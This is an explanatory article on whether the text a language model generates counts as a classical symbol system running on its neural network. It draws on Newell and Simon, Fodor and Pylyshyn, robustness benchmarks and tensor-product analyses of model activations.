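# Is a language model's generated text a symbol system running on a neural network?

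## Tokens, network activity and Newell and Simon's symbol systems

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a vast body of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The network only does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, but its input and output are text. Many current models write out pages of intermediate working before they answer, and this working becomes part of the input for what they write next.

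In their Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon defined a class of machine that works by building and transforming structures of symbols, and hypothesized that general intelligence requires such a machine. Nobody designed language models to fit this definition, but the text a model generates and then takes as input consists of separate, repeatable marks. One can therefore ask whether that text is a symbol system in Newell and Simon's sense, with the neural network as the machine underneath.

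### From text to tokens and back

A language model works on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, usually words or parts of words. A program called the tokeniser splits text into tokens before it reaches the network, and the splits need not fall where a reader would put them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are only labels, and their relative size has no meaning.

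For each label, the network looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers mix information from earlier positions into each vector, and feed-forward layers then transform each vector separately. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Researchers call the numbers computed inside the network its activations.

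The last layer gives a score $\ell_i$ to every item $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the current tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token but does not select one.

A short piece of ordinary code chooses the next token. It can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities the network has computed. It then appends the chosen token to the sequence, and the next forward pass runs on the longer sequence. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides the process into five operations: tokenise, forward, select, append and render, where rendering converts tokens into the characters on the screen. Tokenising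 happens once, and the other four operations repeat until an end marker or a length limit stops them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it makes clear that the network takes the sequence of tokens as input, not the characters on the screen.

That sequence is the token stream. It holds the user's question, any reasoning the model has written and the answer so far. The context window limits how much of the stream a model can take into account at once.

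Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compress the whole cycle into one line. If $S_k$ is the token stream at step $k$, and $M$ is the network together with the code that selects a token, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The equation leaves no room for any other memory: each pass has to work from the tokens alone. In practice the software does keep some activations from one pass to the next, in a store called a key-value cache, but this only saves time. As Levy and colleagues point out, the cache carries nothing that the network could not compute again from the tokens. They compare the model's position to that of a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add a single word to the board before each reset. Such a person would soon start writing down intermediate results, perhaps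 in a private shorthand.

### 47 × 38, one token at a time

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as tokens before its answer. Take 47 × 38. A current model may well get this right without any working, but the problem is small enough to follow all the way through. If a user asks for the steps, the model might write:

47 × 30 = 1,410; 47 × 8 = 376; 1,410 + 376 = 1,786.

The number of tokens this takes depends on the tokeniser. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models give each digit its own token, whereas the latest open GPT models and newer versions of Llama have a single token for every number of one, two or three digits. Generating 376 therefore takes three forward passes under the first scheme and one under the second. The digit-by-digit model must also output the 3 before the 7 and the 6, so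 to get the 3 right, the network must have computed within one pass that the product lies between 300 and 399. A child multiplying on paper, carrying from the right, finds the digits in the opposite order.

A comma can change how a number is split into tokens. A tokeniser that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1786 into 178 and 6, but it splits 1,786 into 1, a comma and 786, which lines up with the thousands. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did markedly better at arithmetic when commas forced the second kind of split, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Both models are old now, and the size of the effect may not carry over to newer ones. Even so, the tokens a model writes need not match the numbers a reader sees.

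The table shows how a model produces the token "376". The model has one token for each number of up to three digits, and the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Stage | What there is at that point | Discrete or continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Token stream so far | "… 47 × 8 =", as a row of vocabulary labels | Discrete |
| Lookup and layers | Vectors and activations at every position | Continuous |
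| Scores and probabilities | A number for every vocabulary item: 0.97 for "376", 0.01 for "366", and so on | Continuous |
| Selection | "376" | Discrete |
| New token stream | "… 47 × 8 = 376" | Discrete |

Activations are only approximately continuous, because a digital computer stores numbers to finite precision. But a tiny change in an activation usually changes the result only slightly, whereas the vocabulary has no token between "376" and "377".

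Selecting a token discards the probability the network gave it, so a 376 with a probability of 0.97 leaves the same token as a 376 with a probability of 0.51. Selection also adds information when the code samples at random, because the activations determine only the probabilities and the token records which outcome was drawn. Every later pass starts from that outcome. By the time the model reaches the addition, the 1,410 and 376 it generated are in its input, just as the user's question is.

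Suppose the draw had produced 367 instead of 376. A network that relied on the written line would add 1,410 and 367 and get 1,777. A network that worked out 47 × 8 again while adding would still write 1,786. When the line is correct, the two networks can write identical text, so finding out which kind a given model is requires an experiment.

### What a scaffold adds

Many of the systems that people now use for programming or research surround a model with ordinary program code, called a scaffold or harness. A model and its scaffold, acting together over many steps, make up a language agent. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the scaffold determines what goes into the model's input, which tools the model may call, where information is stored, how results come back, when to check the work, how to recover from a failure and when to stop.

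The loop at the centre of such a program is short. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one in which the code first builds a system prompt, a standing text that covers the agent's role, its saved memory, directions for using each tool and rules of behaviour. The code then assembles the conversation so far, calls the model and examines the output. If the output is a final answer, the code delivers it. If the output is a tool call, such as a request to read a file, run a command, search the web or start a second agent, the code carries out the request, collects the result and repeats the loop. The code also condenses the accumulated text when it grows past a threshold.

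A model inside such a loop can write a tool call to multiply 47 by 38 instead of doing the multiplication itself. The scaffold recognises the call, runs it and places 1786 in the token stream. Each forward pass still begins from a row of tokens, but some of those tokens now come from a program that computed them exactly. The scaffold can also save files that outlast any context window. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from considerations like these that agency is "not located in the model alone" and comes from the coupling between the model and its environment.

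### How one machine runs on another

Describing text as a system that runs on a network borrows an idea from software. A Java program, for example, is translated into instructions for the Java Virtual Machine rather than for a particular computer's chip. Oracle, the company behind Java, describes this virtual machine as "an abstract computing machine" with its own instruction set and memory areas. An ordinary program on each computer imitates that machine, instruction by instruction, so the same Java code runs on any computer that has such a program. Someone who knows the virtual machine's rules can say which instruction it is executing, what its memory holds and what it will do next, without knowing anything about the chip. Emulators, which let a new computer run the games of a 1980s console, work on the same principle.

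*The Knowledge Level*, Newell's 1980 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, places this idea within a stack of levels. Electronic devices are at the bottom. Above them, in order, are circuits, logic, the registers that hold and pass on groups of bits, and programs, which Newell also called the symbol level. Each level has its own medium, such as current and voltage for circuits, bits for logic, and symbolic expressions for programs. Going up the stack, processing changes from continuous to discrete and from parallel to serial. One can define a level in its own terms, as a programming manual does, or by constructing it from the parts of the level below. Newell held that neither definition is more fundamental and that both must exist and agree.

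Newell also insisted that a level of this sort is more than a convenient way of talking. An arbitrary electronic circuit can't be described in terms of logic, because only specially constructed circuits behave as logic gates do. By the same reasoning, establishing that a given network has a symbol level takes evidence, not just a decision to describe it in symbolic terms. But Newell allowed that real levels are approximate. A fault at a lower level can cause behaviour that can't be explained at the higher level, and computers are still useful.

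The Java virtual machine has a written specification, and engineers build programs to match it. But for a language model, training produces the network first, and researchers must then find out what rules, if any, govern how each written step leads to the next.

Many cognitive scientists prefer the division made by David Marr, a theorist of vision, between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical material that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and cautions that procedure and physical realisation are harder to separate in neural networks. It also recalls Newell's proposal to split the middle level into an algorithm and the architecture that executes it. The claim that reasoning in text runs on a network concerns this distinction between algorithm and architecture.

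### Newell and Simon's definition

Newell and Simon define a symbol as a physical pattern that can occur as a component of a larger structure, called an expression or symbol structure. An expression consists of several symbols related in some physical way, such as being next to one another. At any moment, a physical symbol system contains a collection of expressions, along with processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy them. The system is a machine that produces, over time, "an evolving collection of symbol structures", and it exists in a world that contains more than its own expressions.

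Newell and Simon called symbol systems "physical" because such systems obey the laws of physics, so engineers can build them, and because the notion of a symbol is not restricted to the symbols people use. Newell's later restatement, *Physical symbol systems* (1980), treats it as a further hypothesis that symbols in this technical sense include the ones people use every day. This matters for language models because their output consists of human words, and a human word need not be a symbol in the technical sense for the machine that prints it.

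The word "token" also has two meanings here. Newell and Simon use it for one occurrence of a symbol, so a symbol that appears twice in an expression has two tokens. A language model's token is an item from its vocabulary, and whether such an item is a symbol in their sense is part of the dispute.

Designation and interpretation relate expressions to objects and processes. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. For example, a file name designates a file because a computer that has the name can open or change the file. Designation in this sense is a form of access and does not require the machine to be aware of any meaning. In the special case where an expression designates a process that the system can carry out, the system can interpret the expression. A stored program is a clear example, because its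 instructions sit in memory as data until the machine executes them.

Newell and Simon presented interpretation and designation as the outcome of a long development. Formal logic had treated proof as a game with meaningless marks. Interpretation came from Turing's work in the 1930s, which showed that a machine could run from a description, and from the computers of the following decade, which kept their programs in memory as data. Designation came only in 1956, with list processing, a style of programming in which an entry in a list can be the address of another list. Colleagues at the time would ask which list finally held the data, and they found it strange to hear that there were only symbols that led to other symbols.

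A system that can designate and interpret must also meet five requirements, which Newell and Simon group under the heading of completeness and closure:

1. A symbol may designate any expression whatsoever, and nothing settles in advance which one. This freedom belongs to single symbols only. What a complex expression designates depends on its symbols and on how they stand to one another.
2. For every process of which the machine is capable, there is an expression that designates it.
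3. There are processes that can create any expression and can modify any expression in arbitrary ways.
4. Expressions are stable. Once they exist, they persist until something explicitly modifies or deletes them.
5. The number of expressions that the system can hold is essentially unbounded.

Newell and Simon kept the list short for lack of space, but added that every item on it has far-reaching consequences. They did not present it as new. They remarked that all general-purpose computers strongly resemble the system it describes, and that a machine running on LISP, a symbol-manipulating language John McCarthy created in 1959–60, resembles it even more closely. A physical symbol system is also an instance of a universal machine, which can do whatever any computing machine can do, given a suitable description. No real device has unlimited memory, which is presumably why the fifth requirement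 contains the word "essentially".

After defining a physical symbol system, Newell and Simon stated their hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." By "necessary" they meant that any system that shows general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any physical symbol system of sufficient size can be organised further to show general intelligence. By "general intelligent action" they meant action of the same scope as human action, in which behaviour suits the system's ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity.

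Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false, and compared it to the doctrine that living things consist of cells and to the germ theory of disease. The familiar argument that a universal computer could in principle carry out any specified computation does not establish the hypothesis, which also claims that minds have a particular architecture. As evidence, they cited twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, played chess or handled language, and computer models that matched how people solve problems. They also cited the lack of a serious rival, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology, the alternatives they considered, had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks.

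### Four views of where the symbols are

Neural networks now appear to be the kind of rival to symbol systems that was missing in 1976. Keller and Eisenmann contrast them with Soar, a 1980s program that explicitly stores and manipulates symbols. A language model represents information as vectors, and neither its architecture nor its training explicitly calls for symbols. Yet such models have solved mathematical problems in written steps that resemble human symbolic reasoning. If a system like this shows general intelligence, either it contains a symbol system somewhere or Newell and Simon were wrong about what intelligence requires.

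The fact that the network runs on a digital computer, which is already a symbol system, doesn't settle the question. A weather simulation also runs on a computer, and nobody concludes that storms manipulate symbols. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is of interest only if the symbols are the ones that produce the intelligent behavior, and in a language model those could be the tokens or something in the network's activity.

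On the classical view, the generated text is the symbol system, and the network is the machine that executes it, using processes that respond to how the parts of an expression fit together. Other researchers place the symbols inside the network, as structures that form in its vectors whether or not the model generates any text. Others consider the symbol system to be the whole agent, including its memory, tools and control code, as in older models of the mind such as Soar and ACT-R. Some hold that reasoning does not need sampled tokens, because a network can carry its intermediate steps forward as vectors.

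## The view that generated text is a classical symbol system

In the 1980s, connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple numerical units, was gaining supporters. To show what they thought those supporters had overlooked, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described an imaginary machine in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). The machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there, it writes P. A language model producing a chain of thought also extends a row of marks according to the marks already there. On the classical view, the two are alike because the model's thinking takes place in the text, and the network is the mechanism that extends it.

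### Symbols with real parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn set two conditions for a classical system. First, its complex expressions have meaningful parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on those parts and their arrangement. Second, its processes apply to expressions because of their form. For example, the step from "P and Q" to P also works when P is itself a long expression, such as "A or B or C".

A small network can mimic that step. Suppose one unit stands for "A and B", another stands for A, and activity in the "A and B" unit excites the A unit. On a diagram of the network, the label "A and B" contains the letter A, but neither unit contains the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that changing every label on the diagram would not affect how the network runs. Changing the symbols on the tape, however, changes what the machine writes next.

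In the written multiplication of 47 by 38, the line "1,410 + 376 = 1,786" physically contains the numeral 376, which also occurs in an earlier line. The tokens that spell it are part of the input to every later forward pass, so it is not just a label on a diagram. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, 376 is a complex expression whose value follows from its digits and their places. If the tokeniser has one token for 376, it is a simple symbol. A classical system can contain both kinds of symbol, and it needs some simple ones. Fragments such as "appiness" fit less well, because a part counts as a constituent only if it has a meaning. In the sentence "John ran and Mary jumped", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the first two words form a constituent, whereas the string "ran and Mary" does not. The symbols of the classical view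 must therefore be words, numerals and sentences, many of which take several tokens.

Fodor and Pylyshyn required more than expressions with real parts. The system's behaviour must also depend on the structure of those expressions. A network that has written 47 × 8 = 376 but later works out the product again, ignoring the written 376, fails this condition. The classical view is therefore partly a claim about what causes the model's behaviour, and it can be false of a model whose written working looks perfect.

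One of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments against networks now supports the classical view of text. They argued that a network cannot have an expandable memory, because adding units changes its connections and so makes it a different machine. A Turing machine, the idealised computer that reads and writes on a tape, remains the same machine however much tape it has. They also noted that people handle difficult sentences better with pencil and paper, which add to their working memory without changing what they know. A chain of thought helps a network in the same way. The text can grow by a thousand lines without changing the network's connections, at least until it fills the context window.

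### Systematicity and its tests

The best-known argument in the 1988 paper concerns what Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A traveller who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, because the phrases are separate items. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers understand both sentences because they build them from the same parts, and that thoughts must have shared parts for the same reason.

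They extended the argument to inference. A person who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store." In a network with a separate unit for each sentence, a designer could wire up one inference and leave out the other. A designer could also build a network without such gaps, so the complaint is that connectionism does not explain why people don't have them. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionists. Either they fail to explain systematicity, or they explain it by building a language of thought out of units and so offer no alternative to the classical theory. Someone who holds that a language model's text is the classical system can accept the second outcome.

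School mathematics problems are a convenient test of whether a process responds to form, because new names and numbers leave a problem's form unchanged. Such a process should also ignore an irrelevant clause, just as it should drop the mention of Susan. GSM-Symbolic, a test set that Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 100 templates built from school problems. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template fixes the constraints and solution steps but leaves names, numbers and other details open. In the original experiments, adding a single irrelevant clause cut the accuracy of some models by up to 65%, and many readers took this as evidence that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

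Later models have mostly closed this gap. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems, altered in several ways and by varying amounts. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one model, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models largely handled paraphrases and changes of format.

Results on harder problems are more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from the AIME, an American school competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some open-weight models, including Qwen3, fell to zero on certain distortions of the text. These drops are not clear evidence against systematicity, because many of the transformations scrambled the way the problem appeared on the page. A classical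 machine would also struggle with scrambled input, since it responds to form. Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that even replacing a word with a synonym changes the course of a classical computation. The changes closest to exchanging John and the girl were substitutions of meaning, and all the models handled those relatively well.

Frontier models still have gaps. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) covers olympiad-style problems altered with new names, plausible distractions, harmless typos, or edits by experts who know which unstated assumptions a solver is likely to make. It lists examples in which the accuracy of frontier models dropped. These examples show that people who look for gaps can still find them, but not how common the gaps are.

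Even perfect scores would not prove that a model is a classical system. A network might handle John and the girl in either order simply because its training text contained many sentences of both kinds. For this reason, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the challenge has survived the success of language models, because nothing built into a network guarantees that if it can represent "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", it can also represent "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". But the paper also finds excellent reasons to doubt the further conclusion that networks can at best implement a classical system.

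### "Mere implementation"

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a classical mind could run on a network. Their example was the VAX, a common computer of the time. Its hardware is a network of elements through which excitation spreads, and each element switches state past a threshold. At the level where it handles representations, though, a VAX is an ordinary stored-program computer, and its wiring does not show that computing consists of spreading excitation. They argued that if the brain is a classical machine that runs on neurons, a theory of the neural network may constrain a theory of thinking no more than biochemistry does.

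For a language model, this means someone who wants to know why it answered 1,786 should read the lines it wrote and can leave the study of its activations to engineers. The position differs from Fodor's in one respect. His language of thought was Mentalese, an inner code that people do not speak, whereas a model's chain of thought is in English, algebra or program code.

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *Language and Thought* (2024) that the success of neural networks vindicates connectionism as an account of the underlying machinery, but that only systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects. He attributes this to compression. Thirty seconds of a low-quality video call takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes. Text leaves out most of the detail that does not matter to people, so a system has far fewer possible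 continuations to consider, which makes inference manageable.

Rothschild's argument establishes that language matters, but its role might be to shape, during training, a network that then reasons in its activations. Models that write long chains of thought are better evidence for the classical view, because they use text while solving a problem. Rothschild drafted his chapter before such models appeared and has since added that they support his conclusions. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) adds that any version of the language of thought also requires hardware that can process language-like representations. A network that has learned to continue human text is an obvious candidate.

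### Search in writing

The second hypothesis in Newell and Simon's 1976 lecture is that symbol systems solve problems by search, generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. Setting a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. Blind search soon becomes impractical, since ten options at each of six steps already make a million sequences. A heuristic is information that steers the search towards promising candidates, and Newell and Simon saw intelligence in using such information to keep the search small.

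Suppose a user asks for two whole numbers that add up to 85 and multiply to 1,786. A model might write:

40 and 45 give 1,800, which is too large. 39 and 46 give 1,794, still too large. 38 and 47 give 1,786, so the numbers are 38 and 47.

The text contains every candidate, test and rejection, and each attempt builds on the one before. The same pattern appears in the transcripts of people thinking aloud that Newell and Simon collected in the 1950s and 1960s. Rothschild mentions AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for board games, as a system that adds a classical search procedure to a neural network. In AlphaZero, ordinary code keeps track of the positions and the network helps guide the search. A chain of thought has no separate code to keep a list of candidates, so the record of the search is whatever the model has written.

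The example also exposes a weakness in the classical view. The search is short because it starts at 40 and 45 instead of 1 and 84. That is a good choice, because 42 × 43 is 1,806, so the two numbers must be close together. But this reason does not appear in the text. The forward pass that produced "40" somehow made it a probable start. If intelligence lies in choosing what to try, much of the intelligence here is in the neural network, which the classical view treats as mere implementation.

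### Natural-language computers

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, compared a model in a scaffold to a computer. In his account, the model corresponds to the processor, the context window to its fast working memory, a database that stores text for later retrieval to the disk, and tools to the drivers that connect a computer to its printer or screen. The scaffold's code is the program. The model operates on strings of text instead of the bits that a conventional processor uses. Millidge suggested treating about 100 generated tokens as one operation. By that measure, GPT-4 performed roughly one operation per second.

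He also noticed that a prompt holds instructions and data in the same form, as a computer's memory does. "Please summarise these documents" is the instruction, and the documents that follow are the data. This is close to the stored program that Newell and Simon took as their clearest case of interpretation. Millidge claimed that the machine is fully general in theory, since one can write a Turing machine's operations in English.

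Erik Meijer later took up the idea in *Virtual Machinations*, which describes language models as "neural computers" that ordinary users can program in conversation, without a formal query language. *Scaffolded LLMs less obvious concerns*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, adopts Millidge's definition of a scaffolded model but cautions that optimism about these systems' internal use of natural language may be premature. If the words in the intermediate text do not carry their usual meaning, a reader learns less from them than the comparison with a program suggests.

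Millidge himself listed limits of the comparison. An instruction to add two numbers has one correct result, but an instruction to summarise a document has many acceptable results, and the quality of the summary varies between models and between runs of the same model. Digital logic has truth tables that fix what each component must do. Nobody has an equivalent for operations on text, or knows a minimal set of them from which all the others can be built. Millidge expected that, until models improved, their operations would be too unreliable to support many layers of abstraction.

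### The missing rules

Millidge's remarks lead to the main objection to the classical view, which is that nobody can state the rules that take one line of text to the next. The computer scientist David Touretzky set out an early form of this objection in *Issues in Symbol Processing* (1987). He explained that engineers design a computer's circuits to carry out a particular set of instructions, so describing the machine by its instructions loses nothing about what it computes. A learning procedure, by contrast, only adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, so connectionists expected a symbolic description of a trained network to be approximate at best.

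Touretzky did not accept their conclusion. He thought that a sufficiently rich task, such as handling language, would force a network to have a symbolic level. He also argued that a rule can describe a system that does not store it. A thermostat's behavior fits the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, turn on the furnace", yet the thermostat contains no written rule and nothing that could read one. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed, writing that a classical machine must have explicit data but that its program can be entirely in the wiring. By this standard, the fact that no rule of multiplication can be read in a model's weights does not count against the view that its generated text is a classical symbol system.

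The thermostat's rule is easy to state from outside, though, and it predicts what the thermostat will do. For a language model, arithmetic predicts that "376" will probably follow "47 × 8 =", but no known rule predicts that the model will start with 47 × 30 rather than 50 × 38. Fodor and Pylyshyn's answer to cases like this is that a classical system can have definite rules even if which rule it applies depends on continuous quantities in the machinery. On this account, each line of the chain of thought is a legitimate step, and the network's probabilities select among the legitimate steps.

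Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, two psychologists then at Edinburgh, thought that this answer conceded too much. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), they accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that this made it irrelevant to psychology. The classical view requires the level of thought to be as independent of its machinery as a program in PROLOG, a logic-based programming language, is of the computer. If the machinery decides which rule applies, a description in terms of symbols leaves out part of the explanation.

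In Chater and Oaksford's central example, someone sees Fred walk past the window at nine in the morning and concludes that he is going to buy his newspaper. The conclusion fails if it is Christmas Day, if Fred is being mugged, or if he is already reading *The Times*. A system of explicit rules would have to list every such exception, and the list would be endless. Grouping the exceptions under headings such as "distracting situations" does not help, because a road accident might distract Fred from buying a paper but not from going to work. They thought networks could do better, because networks generalise by similarity. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will tend to infer that gorillas do too, without an explicit rule about apes.

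A current model given Fred's story might write "It is Christmas Day, so the shop is probably shut." The inference from the date to the closed shop would look classical, but the model would have picked out Christmas as relevant, and ignored Fred's coat, without writing out that selection.

An experiment with GSM-Symbolic supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026) compared written reasoning with a method in which the model translates a problem into a program and a Python interpreter runs it. The interpreter is a classical symbol system with published rules, yet this method was the least robust when names and numbers changed. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that an interpreter carries out a mistaken translation exactly, whereas a model reasoning in prose may still recover from a mistake. If that is right, written reasoning is reliable partly because the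 network can depart from what the text strictly implies.

One could measure how independent the text is of the network that produced it by giving a half-finished chain of thought to a different network, as one can move a Java program to a different computer. Millidge observed that in practice scaffolds accumulate prompts and safeguards that suit one model, so replacing that model is rarely as simple as it should be. He attributed this to immature tools and expected portability to improve. But to the extent that two models continue the same chain of thought differently, the text alone does not determine the next step.

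Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definitions raise another difficulty for the classical view. They counted any level at which a system's states represent the world as a cognitive level. So they refused to treat most connectionist models of their day as mere implementation, since the designers had given the units meanings. If the features in a language model's vector for "bat" represent bats, then the network's activity is also a cognitive level, and the written text cannot be the only place to look for symbols.

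## The view that symbols form inside the network's vectors

A network that answers 4 − 7 correctly must encode the order of the numbers in its activations before it writes anything. Some researchers think it does this by building symbol structures in those activations. If they are right, a model has an internal symbol system even when it answers with a single word, and its written reasoning is a second symbol system running on top of the first.

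### The binding problem

Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to particular vectors inside trained networks. In one case, strengthening the vector for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model keep bringing up the bridge. A popular assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

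A sum of vectors does not depend on order, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would therefore have the same vector, as would 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. To tell them apart, a network must somehow tie each element to its place in a structure. Cognitive scientists, who usually have the brain in mind, call this the binding problem.

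A network could avoid the problem by using one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models do this, because a model would need a separate vector for every word in every position. Such a network would also resemble Fodor and Pylyshyn's traveller with a phrase book, since having one of the two vectors would not help it with the other.

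### Tensor products

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published a solution, the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as elements, called fillers, in places, called roles. In the fraction 3/7, the filler 3 has the role of numerator and the filler 7 has the role of denominator. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product, written ⊗, binds a filler to a role by multiplying each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. The sum of the tensor products for all the pairs represents the whole structure.

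Pairs of letters make the simplest case. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the role "first" be [1, 0] and the role "second" be [0, 1]. Then

$$\text{CA} = 3\,[1,0] + 1\,[0,1] = [3,1]$$

$$\text{AC} = 1\,[1,0] + 3\,[0,1] = [1,3]$$

Without roles, the letters in both pairs add up to 4, as do the letters in BB. We can also work backwards from the vector to the letters. Multiplying [3, 1] entry by entry with the role "first" and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, the number for C.

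With these roles, anyone can read the letters off the vector. Suppose instead that "first" is [1, 1] and "second" is [1, −1]. Then CA is [4, 2] and AC is [4, −2], and neither vector contains a 3 or a 1. Half the sum of the two entries still gives the first letter, and half the difference gives the second. The letters can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A vector can therefore have an orderly structure that isn't obvious from its numbers.

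The general form that McCoy and colleagues use is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th filler and its role, $W$ stretches, rotates or resizes the result, and $b$ shifts it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn required complex symbols to contain their parts, as a written line contains its numerals. A tensor product contains its parts only in the way a sum contains the numbers added to make it. In the vector [4, 2], for example, the C and the A each contribute to both entries. Such parts play a role in the network's computation only if the rest of the network responds to them separately, and finding that out takes an experiment.

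### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

Nobody designs language models to use tensor products, but they might learn to. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, investigated this with a method called DISCOVER. They explain it with a small network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The network's encoder turns the list into a single vector. Its decoder writes out the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order.

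The researchers first guess what the roles are, for example that each letter's role is its position counted from both ends of the list. They then adjust the vectors in the equation above until its output is as close as possible to the encoder's. In a final substitution test, they give the decoder the equation's vector instead of the encoder's and count how often it still writes the whole list correctly.

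With positions counted from both ends, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten trained networks. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left did badly, which makes sense for a network that reverses lists. These failures show that the equation cannot fit just anything. Success also did not simply reflect the number of adjustable values, since a scheme that identified each letter by its neighbours had 729 roles but did worse than counting from both ends, which had 21.

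The result held for four types of network on three tasks: copying lists, reversing them and interleaving letters from the two ends. The lowest average accuracy was 97.3%. When the networks sorted letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, an equation without positions worked reasonably well. So the networks seem to encode only as much structure as their task requires.

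Language models are harder to test because they have a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues started with the vector for the full stop, the first place where a model has the whole sentence available. They examined seven open-weight models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b. For each, they trained a separate small network to reconstruct the preceding sentence or list of words from that vector. These networks perfectly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", both from the models' own vectors and from the equation's.

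On more varied sentences, at the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the small network reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real vectors but 96% from the vectors produced by the equation, even though it had trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have a noisy form of the tensor product structure and that the equation supplies a clean version. But a separate network reconstructed the sentences, so a language model could carry this information without using it.

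### Four domains in one model

The next experiment therefore used GPT-OSS-20b itself. McCoy and colleagues gave it six tasks from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. They replaced the vectors at all 25 layers for the part of the prompt that varied between problems, then let the model answer. The prompt had the model give its final answer directly, without writing a chain of thought.

The best results came from roles written for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object". This scheme also treats the vector for each token as holding that token and all the earlier ones, each with a role that reflects its relation to the current token. With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36% of what it achieved with its own vectors, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Unaltered, GPT-OSS scored 76% on logic problems, 94% on turning active sentences into passive ones and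 more than 96% on everything else.

If the network uses the parts of these structures, changing one part should change its answer predictably. McCoy and colleagues give the example "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". Subtracting the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and adding the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective should make the network behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

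They tested edits of this kind while GPT-OSS was changing past-tense sentences to the present tense. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject had the intended effect 98% of the time, and moving a relative clause did so 95.8% of the time. In arithmetic, they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

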